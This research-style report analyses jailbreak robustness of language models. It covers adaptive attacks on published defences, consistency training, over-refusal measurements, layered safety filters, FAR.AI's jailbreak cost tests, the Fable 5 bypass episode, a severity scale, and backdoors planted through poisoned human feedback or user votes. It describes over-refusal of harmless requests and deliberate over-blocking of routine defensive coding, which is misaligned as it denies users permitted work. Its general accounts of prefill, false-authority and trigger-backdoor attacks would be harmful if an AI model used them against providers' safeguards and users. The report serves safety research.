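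### Whether anyone can find the prompt

A model can have good practical security even if some prompt would succeed against it, as long as that prompt is hard enough to find. Passwords are useful for the same reason, although every locked account has one that opens it. A seven-sentence prompt might have about 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 sequences of that length, and an attacker who knows that one of them works still has to find it.

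Wolf and colleagues have a partial answer. They prove, with one more assumption that limits how much the evidence varies, that most sufficiently long texts generated by the bad component would work as prompts, so an attacker who could sample from it wouldn't need to search for one. Their disagreeable copy of Llama shows that a substitute for the bad component can be good enough. But they made the copy from the weights of the model they were attacking, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

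The other two arguments leave a larger gap. Su and colleagues assume that the attacker can shift the answer probabilities, which is much of what an attacker would have to achieve. Chen and colleagues study continuous changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. Someone typing into a chat window can only choose whole tokens, and there may be no token that moves those numbers in the right direction.

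These theorems still give a reason not to treat a failed search as proof that no successful prompt exists. None of them establishes how much effort it takes to find one, so researchers have to measure that.

### Filters and account bans

All three arguments are about the model alone. A deployed chatbot may also have a safety classifier that checks prompts and answers, and its provider may suspend accounts that keep triggering it. Wolf and colleagues' theorem about choosing the best of n answers doesn't cover such a classifier, because it assumes that the system always returns one of the answers, and a classifier can block them all.

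The theorem's prompts may also be easy for the filter to recognise. They contain a lot of text that a bad author would be much more likely to write than a good one, and the filter can look for the same difference. An attacker then needs a prompt that gives the model strong evidence of a bad author without triggering the filter, and none of the theorems guarantees that one exists. Account bans penalise every failed attempt, which matters most when the attacker needs many attempts.

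The arguments still apply in full to open models, since anyone who runs one can leave out the filters. For closed models, the arguments give developers a reason not to rely on refusal training alone. They don't show that the whole system must fail, but adding a classifier doesn't prove that the system is safe either, because a classifier is also a trained model that makes mistakes.

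## Training on attacks, and the harmless requests it makes models refuse

Even if some prompt will always defeat a model, developers can look for the easy ones first and train the model to refuse them. This process, called adversarial training, is a loop. Testers attack the model until it gives a harmful answer. Someone then writes the answer it should have given, or picks the better of two answers, and the developers retrain the model on the result. The testers then attack the retrained model, which may have different weaknesses.

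Ideally, the loop would solve

minimise over the weights: average over requests of (maximum over disguises of the loss)

where the loss is high when the model complies with a harmful request. Ordinary preference training has no maximum, because it targets average behaviour.

Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation or human work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) mentions an automated attack that sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Human testers are often better at finding attacks, but they have to be paid. Many developers of defences therefore train on a fixed set of known attacks instead of searching again after each round.

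### Why known attacks don't cover new ones

Suppose 200 disguises get past a model, and training fixes 190 of them. A test that uses only those 190 will find no successful attacks. An attacker who tries all 200 in random order will reach one of the other ten after about 18 tries on average, or sooner if the refusals give useful hints. Training on the 190 would probably fix some of the ten as well, but the attacker can look for disguises unlike any in the training data.

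A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, like the 190. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and changes the attack to get around it. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

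Three of the 12 defences relied on training against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the requests. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, which targets prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time in a static test and 96% of the time in an adaptive one. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search.

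Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image classifiers, where training on fixed attacks also failed. Generating new attacks during training did help, but only against the kinds of attack that were generated.

They gave their attackers a large computing budget to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. A defence that fails this test may still make attacks require more computing, but they argue that it isn't secure in any strong sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

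### How five defences compare

Circuit Breakers did much better in the jailbreak survey *SoK*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues, which compared five defences against 13 published attacks on two small open models. The survey measures the proportional cut in attack success:

defence success = (rate without the defence − rate with it) / rate without it

If a defence lowers attack success from 80% to 20%, its score is 75%. The table averages the scores over the 13 attacks.

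| Defence | How it works | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful internal states | 71% | 77% | 0.2 s |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the prompt | 31% | 91% | 1.4 s |
| Hidden State Guard | Checks the model's internal state before it answers | 88% | 92% | 3.2 s |
| LlamaGuard | Has a separate model check for harmful content | 69% | 58% | 0.8 s |
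| Aligner | Has a second model rewrite the answer | 45% | 39% | 29.7 s |

Training adds almost no overhead to each answer. Safety instructions also add little, but they worked well only on Llama, which the survey attributes to Llama's stronger safety training. No defence was reliable against an attack that spreads a harmful aim over several messages. Hidden State Guard, the best defence on average, cut that attack's success by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama, and Circuit Breakers cut it by 24% on Llama.

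These were general-purpose attacks, and the ranking could change if an attacker designed one for each defence.

### The same refusal for a plain and a disguised request

Consistency training teaches a model to refuse a disguised request by training it on its own refusal of the plain version, so nobody has to write or compare answers.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. The student copy sees the disguised request and writes a reply. The teacher copy, whose weights stay fixed, sees the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's reply. The penalty on each token is

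log(student's probability given the disguised request) − log(teacher's probability given the plain request)

If the student gives a complying first word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the penalty is log(500), or about 6.2. The total penalty, averaged over the student's replies, is a KL divergence. It pulls the model towards its old behaviour on a safer prompt, much as Su and colleagues' proposal does.

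The teacher scores each of the student's tokens given the earlier ones, so if the teacher's own refusals are shallow, it probably corrects mostly the student's opening words.

The researchers trained three open models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a version disguised by role-play or a fictional scenario. Their baseline used the same pairs, but the teacher wrote refusals in advance and the student learned to imitate them. On a static test with 100 new requests, attacks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time before training and at most about 4% after training with either method.

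For the adaptive test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each target. Each attacking model had eight sessions of up to five attempts for each of 83 requests. The table shows the attackers' success rates alongside results from two tests of ability.

| Model | Further training | Attack success | Maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
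| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitating fixed refusals | 16.9% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | On-policy consistency | 0% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitating fixed refusals | 12.0% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | On-policy consistency | 1.2% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Imitating fixed refusals | 0% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
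| gpt-oss-20b | On-policy consistency | 0% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

Training gpt-oss-20b by imitation gave it a perfect defence, but a worthless one, because the model could hardly do anything else afterwards. On-policy training was much better, but Qwen3-8B still lost 22 points in maths and 19 on a test of graduate-level science, which is too much to call "minimal".

The robustness results are impressive for so little data. The attacks succeeded on none of the 83 requests, though their true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. The attacking model also started from examples in the same role-play style as the training data, so these results are weaker evidence about other kinds of disguise. The model being defended learns nothing from this method when it complies with the plain request too.

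### Learning from trick questions

A developer might teach a model a more general skill instead of trying to cover every disguise. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained models on "cunning data", 72,000 trick questions derived from posts on Ruozhiba, a Chinese online forum. One of the paper's examples is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model may recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to get there too. The researchers hoped that a model trained to notice such traps would also notice a harmful aim behind an innocent-looking request.

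The training again used a student and a fixed teacher. Only the teacher received a note explaining the trap, and it supervised the student's own answers. Ordinary safety training followed, with 2,500 plainly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, none of which were jailbreaks.

The researchers tested three open models on three sets of jailbreaks. In all nine comparisons, models given the trick questions before safety training did better than models with safety training alone, giving unsafe or controversial answers 12 percentage points less often on average. An analysis of the models' visible reasoning suggests they improved because they applied safety rules more often. The trick questions hardly changed how often a model worked out what the user was really asking for, but the share of cases in which it also applied a safety rule before planning a harmful answer rose by about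 15 percentage points.

The gain was much smaller when Wang and colleagues added the trick questions to SInternal, a stronger method that trains a model to check the safety of answers. The average attack success rate fell from 17.40% to 15.05%. All the improvement came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Across the six comparisons for the two Qwen3 models, the average attack success rate rose by about 0.4 percentage points.

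The researchers ran each version once, so differences this small could be chance. The 12-point result is promising, but its explanation is uncertain because they didn't separate the effect of the trick questions from that of the training method, or test the data without the 681 questions they had labelled safety-related.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Human comparisons show a model which answers people prefer, but the model has to infer the rule behind those preferences. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach the rule directly. The company first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then put the relevant safety policy in the prompt, had the model reason about it and answer, and used a reward model to filter the results. Next it removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce the filtered reasoning and answers.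 Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that was given the policy. The process needed no human-written answers.

OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and leading rivals of the time, while refusing fewer harmless requests. The jailbreak survey later gave this some support. Of the ten models it tested, all released by 2025, o1-mini had the lowest average attack success rate, at 16.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest deliberative alignment as one cause. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet (23.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (23.6%) were not far behind, and the survey lists RLHF and guardrails for those two, not deliberative alignment. Two of the 13 attacks still succeeded against o1-mini more than half the time.

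Smaller models can learn the form of safety reasoning without becoming reliably safe. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones, then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts a model had failed on, more than half of its answers were safe, which is little protection against someone who can repeat the prompt.

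The unsafe answers also tended to be those where the trained model differed least from its base model. When the researchers picked the answer in each set of eight whose internal representation was least like the base model's, attack success fell by about 28% to 35% in relative terms. Scores on maths and general knowledge also fell, by 7.6% and 11.4% respectively.

The reasoning may not need to be elaborate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which simple reasoning examples produced comparable gains in safety.

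### When the model refuses too much

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Evaluators measure it by sending a model such requests and counting how many it refuses. Some tests use ordinary instructions, while XSTest is harder because its 250 harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) combines both kinds of error into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful requests that the model refuses) and precision (the share of its refusals that were of harmful requests). Precision depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If a model refuses 90% of 500 harmful requests and 1% of 500 harmless ones, its precision is 99%.

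Now suppose that only one request in 10,000 is harmful, as might be true of a popular chatbot. A model that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests would refuse about 100 of them for every harmful request it receives. Its precision would then be below 1%, even though it behaves as it did in the test.

A developer can trade missed harmful requests against false refusals by changing how suspicious a request must look before the model refuses it. For example, a model might give each request a suspicion score, with scores normally distributed around 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 would then refuse 1% of harmless requests and 75% of harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 1.36 would catch 95% of harmful requests but refuse almost 9% of harmless ones. If there were 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, that would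 mean nearly 900 false refusals per harmful request. If training instead raised the average score of harmful requests to 4, the original threshold would catch 95% of them with no extra false refusals.

Some safety training seems mostly to lower the model's threshold for refusing. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports that a comparison defence cut the average success of six attacks on Llama 2 7B from 14.2% to 2.2%, but compliance with harmless XSTest prompts also fell, from 72% to 30%. Compliance with ordinary instructions fell only from 99.3% to 96.6%, but if those failures were all refusals and one request in 10,000 were harmful, false refusals would rise from about 70 to about 340 per harmful request.

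Wang and colleagues found a smaller increase in false refusals. Safety training raised refusals on XSTest from 4–5% to 6–8%, and adding the trick questions first raised them to 8–9%. The trick questions alone reduced attack success in eight of nine comparisons and slightly reduced false refusals, which suggests that the models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But false refusals fell by at most two percentage points, or five of the 250 prompts.

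Coalson and Hong tried to improve robustness without making models refuse more harmless requests, by running the adversarial training loop on the model's internal activations. They had found that a model's refusals could depend on a single direction in those activations, and that six jailbreaks all weakened that direction. Their training blocks it, teaches the model to refuse without it, then finds and blocks the next one. It also keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. On average, attack success fell to 1.6% and the models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts. However, the training data included 200 prompts from XSTest, so the models may refuse more often on less familiar harmless prompts.

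Refusing more often doesn't by itself make a model robust. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Differences in training could hide a trade-off that each developer still faces, but some models did badly on both measures. Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

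## What refusal training adds when filters surround the model

Most commercial chatbots combine refusal training with other safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests, though it doesn't always succeed. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks prompts or answers and can block them even when the chatbot doesn't refuse. With account and access controls, a provider limits who can use a model, for example by suspending a user or offering its most dangerous model only to organisations it trusts. Providers can also search past conversations for patterns of misuse. This monitoring happens too late to block an answer, but it can lead to a ban or a better classifier.

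Refusal training changes the model's weights, so every copy of the model keeps the refusals, at least until someone fine-tunes them away. The other safeguards exist only where a provider runs them, but a provider can replace a classifier without retraining the chatbot, which helps when a new jailbreak appears.

### When a second layer helps

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 prompts. If there were no filter, 100 of them would get a harmful answer from the model. If there were a filter but no refusal training, 100 would also succeed. The number that get past both depends on how far the failures overlap:

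share past both = share past the filter × share of those that the model answers

Suppose that out of 1,000 jailbreak prompts, the filter misses 100 and the model, tested without the filter, answers 100. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the model answers a tenth of the prompts that the filter misses, so 10 succeed. If the correlation between the failures is 0.5, 55 succeed. If the filter misses exactly the prompts that the model answers, all 100 succeed and the second layer adds no protection.

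Behind a filter, refusal training adds protection only on prompts that the filter misses and the model refuses. In the example, there are 90 such prompts if the filter's failures and the model's are unrelated, 45 if their correlation is 0.5, and none if the failures are identical. The model's refusal rate is the same in all three cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to work out how much the training adds. On plain harmful requests, it may add nothing. In FAR.AI's test of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system blocked all such requests before the model could answer.

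The chatbot and the filter are likely to fail on some of the same requests if they were trained on similar examples. For instance, a request may get past both if it uses an encoding that was missing from the chatbot's safety training and from the filter's training data. A filter that reads the answer can still catch what a prompt filter misses, unless the attacker has also got the model to encode its answer. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend that providers monitor the model's hidden reasoning too. The reasoning doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about style, so it may show signs of harmful content that the answer disguises.

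They also recommend probes on the model's internal activations, which they consider harder to bypass than text filters in many cases. In the multilingual experiments described earlier, probes could work even in languages where refusals often failed.

Some requests can't be judged from their text alone. A security tester hired to break into a company's network may ask for the same help as a criminal. The model and the filter will treat both requests alike, so only information about the user can distinguish them.

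Even if the layers fail independently, they give less protection when an attacker can work on one layer at a time. Suppose one disguise in 100 gets past the model, one in 100 of a different kind gets past the filter, and the attacker can combine the two kinds. Trying random combinations would take 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who could tell which layer had stopped each attempt might need only about 200.

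Extra layers also stop more harmless requests. If the model refuses 2% of them and the filter blocks 3%, and these errors are independent, the two together stop about 4.9%. Developers would therefore like the layers to miss different harmful requests but wrongly stop the same harmless ones.

### What FAR.AI's tests found

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, tests each company's safeguards together by sending prompts through the company's public API. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 embed the harmful request, for instance in a story or an unfinished document. The others add features such as a persona, a false claim of authority, an encoding or a follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose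 500 more.

They screened each combination on 8 requests in a domain and then on 24, and ran the full test only on combinations that succeeded on at least half of the requests both times. The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one domain. The costs are for random search.

| System | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
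|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok for cyberattacks alone at $24. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had also found. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the success rates of the expert and random search had a rank correlation of 0.93.

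All four systems almost always refused or blocked plain harmful requests, so the hundredfold difference in cost appeared only under attack. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible, but the two companies may also have better refusal training, and the test can't separate these explanations.

A comparison of two versions of Grok also doesn't separate the effect of filters from that of refusal training. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while defences in the other four domains stayed about as weak or became weaker. A new biology filter or more refusal training on biology could have caused this.

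FAR.AI had already tested the safeguards built into DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, in May 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that the model refused every direct harmful request. They then tried three attacks:

| Attack | Time to prepare | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak written for the previous model | 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authorisation | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
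| A false safety assessment placed at the start of the reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The success rate was at least 98% in every domain, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. This is close to a test of refusal training alone. The researchers used DeepSeek's own service, so any filter it runs was also in place, but it can't have stopped much.

A newer FAR.AI test had a similar result. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time. One would expect this if the model's alignment is shallow.

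Attackers didn't always need a jailbreak for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes found the model helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without resistance.

### What an ablation would need

These results suggest that refusals alone do little to stop a prepared attacker, and that the most robust systems have other defences as well. But DeepSeek and Fable 5 differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much protection refusals add to a good filter.

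Measuring what refusal training adds would take an ablation, which means running the same attacks on a system with and without refusal training and keeping everything else the same. Researchers would also have to let the attacker adapt to each version, since the best attack on the filters alone may not be the best attack on the filters and refusal training together. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a leading commercial system. The provider would probably have to run it, because outsiders can't remove a closed model's refusals or switch off its filters.

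Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared Kimi K3 with and without the provider's filter. The version without the filter also ran on another company's servers with reasoning turned off, so the filter isn't the only possible cause of any difference. Because both versions had refusal training, even a comparison that changed only the filter couldn't measure how much that training adds when a filter is already in place.

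Anthropic could make a closer comparison by sending the same attacks to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5, which is available only to selected organisations, has fewer safeguards, so the test would show how much Fable 5's extra safeguards achieve. Separating the effect of refusals from that of filters would require a third version.

### How Anthropic filters cybersecurity requests

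Cybersecurity is a hard subject to filter because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, or finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
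| Benign | Debugging or secure coding | Allow, with some mistakes |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests to maintain what it calls a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a small error is less likely to let a harmful one past. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier release.

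The margin is also meant to limit the harm from minor jailbreaks. A prompt that slightly shifts the classifier's output may unlock only a task that Anthropic considers fairly harmless but blocks anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak is more serious because it unlocks a single dangerous task.

The margin inconveniences users less than an ordinary refusal would, because the system tells them about the block and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone whose debugging request triggers a false alarm can still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The classifier therefore mostly limits access to Fable 5's extra ability, and protection against a harmful request then depends on the older model's own safeguards.

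### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

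The government cited national security. Its later statements were more about cooperation and testing than about the danger of this bypass. On 26 June it let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's return and fallout* quotes a letter from that day in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

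Anthropic considers the bypass minor. Its staff found the same flaws using weaker models, such as Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5. All eight models they tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. In the company's view, the technique allowed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and an attacker would have gained nothing that other models didn't already offer.

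The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the particular flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. A prompt that gets past a filter on an easy task might also do so on a harder one, where weaker models could no longer match the result. Anthropic's more important claim is that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to the Mythos class, and the comparison can't establish that.

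By Anthropic's own categories, the bypass also seems to have gone beyond the margin at least once, when it yielded exploit code. The list of categories, published after the episode, puts exploit development under high-risk dual use. It has an exception for finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find, but none for developing exploits. A demonstration may still be far from a usable weapon.

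Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to a technique the developers already knew about, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new variations.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. On a popular coding tool, even a small increase would affect many people. An increase of half a percentage point would mean 5,000 more false alarms per million harmless requests.

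The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users found the model too restrictive when it first came out. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports complaints from security professionals that the original safeguards blocked routine defensive work. In the same weeks, the government considered those safeguards too weak.

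Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also takes this summary from Anthropic. If the summary is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the old safeguards even though Amazon had found a way around them.

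Later results support the view that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak. FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, after the new classifier was in place. In August, the security company F5 ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last (*Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not*, 2026). But FAR.AI's test sends only harmful requests, so it doesn't penalise a classifier for blocking too much harmless work.

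### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about severity, which AI companies and governments had no common way to measure. In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that it had been working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

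Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools that are already available. The top score is for output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up experts' work. A jailbreak scores lower if much of its output is wrong and an expert has to pick out the useful parts.

Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

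Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first try scores higher than one that takes many retries and careful prompting.

The last axis, discoverability, is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero.

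Adding the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

Adding the scores makes sense if risk is roughly a product:

risk ≈ gain per use × number of uses × ease of use × availability

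Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by some factor. A gain of zero makes the whole product zero, so scoring can stop there. But a zero on another axis can't mean zero risk, because a confidential jailbreak with a large gain is still dangerous if it leaks. The draft scale also weights points equally across axes, and it may take experience with real incidents to show whether that is right.

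The most debatable feature is that the baseline moves as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when nothing else could, the capability gain would have been high. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would score zero.

This is reasonable for a single finding. But the baseline includes other companies' models, so one developer's weak safeguards can lower the severity score of another's jailbreak. If an easily jailbroken Grok can do a task, getting Fable 5 to do it adds little. A government that wants to make the task harder for everyone would have to get both fixed, even if each bypass looks minor because the other exists.

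Anthropic's argument about the Amazon bypass fits this scale closely. If weaker models could do everything the technique unlocked, the technique would add no capability and would score CJS-0. Anthropic was already making that argument when it proposed the scale, so it would be useful for outsiders to score the same cases independently.

### Holding back new models

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This pause is separate from the training delay that Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

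Anthropic had one of the two most robust systems in FAR.AI's test, so the decision suggests that filters good enough for Fable 5 may not be good enough for its successors. An attacker gains more from the same bypass when the model is more capable. Widening the safety margin again would block more dangerous requests, but it would also block more ordinary programming and defensive work.

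## Attackers who supply the feedback

Poisoned feedback changes the model itself, whereas a jailbreak changes only the model's input. The attacker submits ratings or prompts designed to plant unwanted behaviour, and the developer unknowingly trains on them. The behaviour then reaches every user and lasts until someone notices it and retrains the model.

An attacker might try to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, such as an unusual word. A backdoor that switches off refusals would give the attacker a universal jailbreak. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss it, because without the trigger the model would refuse as usual.

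### One dishonest rater

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined an attacker working as a rater for a project like Bai and colleagues', where the same person writes a prompt and picks the better of two answers. The attacker writes harmful prompts that include the trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better. To simulate this, the researchers altered some of Anthropic's published harmlessness comparisons and trained Llama 2 models on the altered dataset.

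Altering 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, the share of pairs in which the model scored the safer answer higher fell from 75% to 44%. Altering 4% lowered that share to about 30%. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy hardly changed even when the researchers altered 10% of the data.

Corrupting the final chatbot required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. The attacker has less control over this stage, because the reward model does the scoring. Training still uses the attacker's prompts, but it can reinforce a harmful answer only if the language model happens to write one. At 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and the reward model scores the harmful answer higher only slightly more often than chance. More poisoned data strengthens the reward model's preference for harmful answers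 and gives training more chances to reinforce them. A second round of reinforcement learning on the same data made the attack work at 3%, though less well than at 5%, which fits this explanation.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates some poisoned feedback because it has to handle honest disagreement between raters. But they found that reinforcement learning spread the backdoor to topics the attacker had not poisoned, whereas training the model to imitate the poisoned examples did not.

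They thought 5% was probably impractical. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and if that many shared the work equally, two dishonest ones could supply 5% of the feedback. With the 324 crowdworkers of Anthropic's red-teaming experiment, it would take 17. The attack also depends on the developer doing no quality checks and using the same prompts in both stages. Whether real attackers have got into a rating workforce is a separate question. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned feedback for image generators, calls such access a premise of its threat model, "not a verifiable fact".

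DPO has no separate reward model, so poisoned data has one less stage to get through. *SAFER* (2025) describes an earlier study in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels could manipulate a model. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a large number, but one who chooses which existing labels to flip may need only a few. The second attacker needs access to the whole dataset, which an ordinary rater doesn't have. Careful selection doesn't always help, since Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning the most harmful conversations corrupted the reward model about as well as poisoning random ones.

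### Votes from ordinary users

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a developer that trains on these votes lets anyone with an account contribute to the training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who can only write prompts and vote. The attacker gets the model to give a false answer some of the time, then upvotes it whenever it appears.

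The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 simulated votes, a tenth of them poisoned. In a multiple-choice test, the model's rate of choosing a false claim about a made-up animal rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack. In another experiment, with false financial news, 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%.

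The attack was much weaker when the question didn't offer the false claim as an option. With up to 5,000 votes, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The main experiments used a training method designed for single up or down votes. With DPO, the rate of false answers to multiple-choice questions was only 11%. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable, but it looks considerably weaker.

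Insecure code was easier to plant than new facts. After training on 200 poisoned votes, the model wrote it in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. If so, refusals could be easier to weaken than facts are to plant, because the base model already complies with harmful requests, but the researchers didn't test this.

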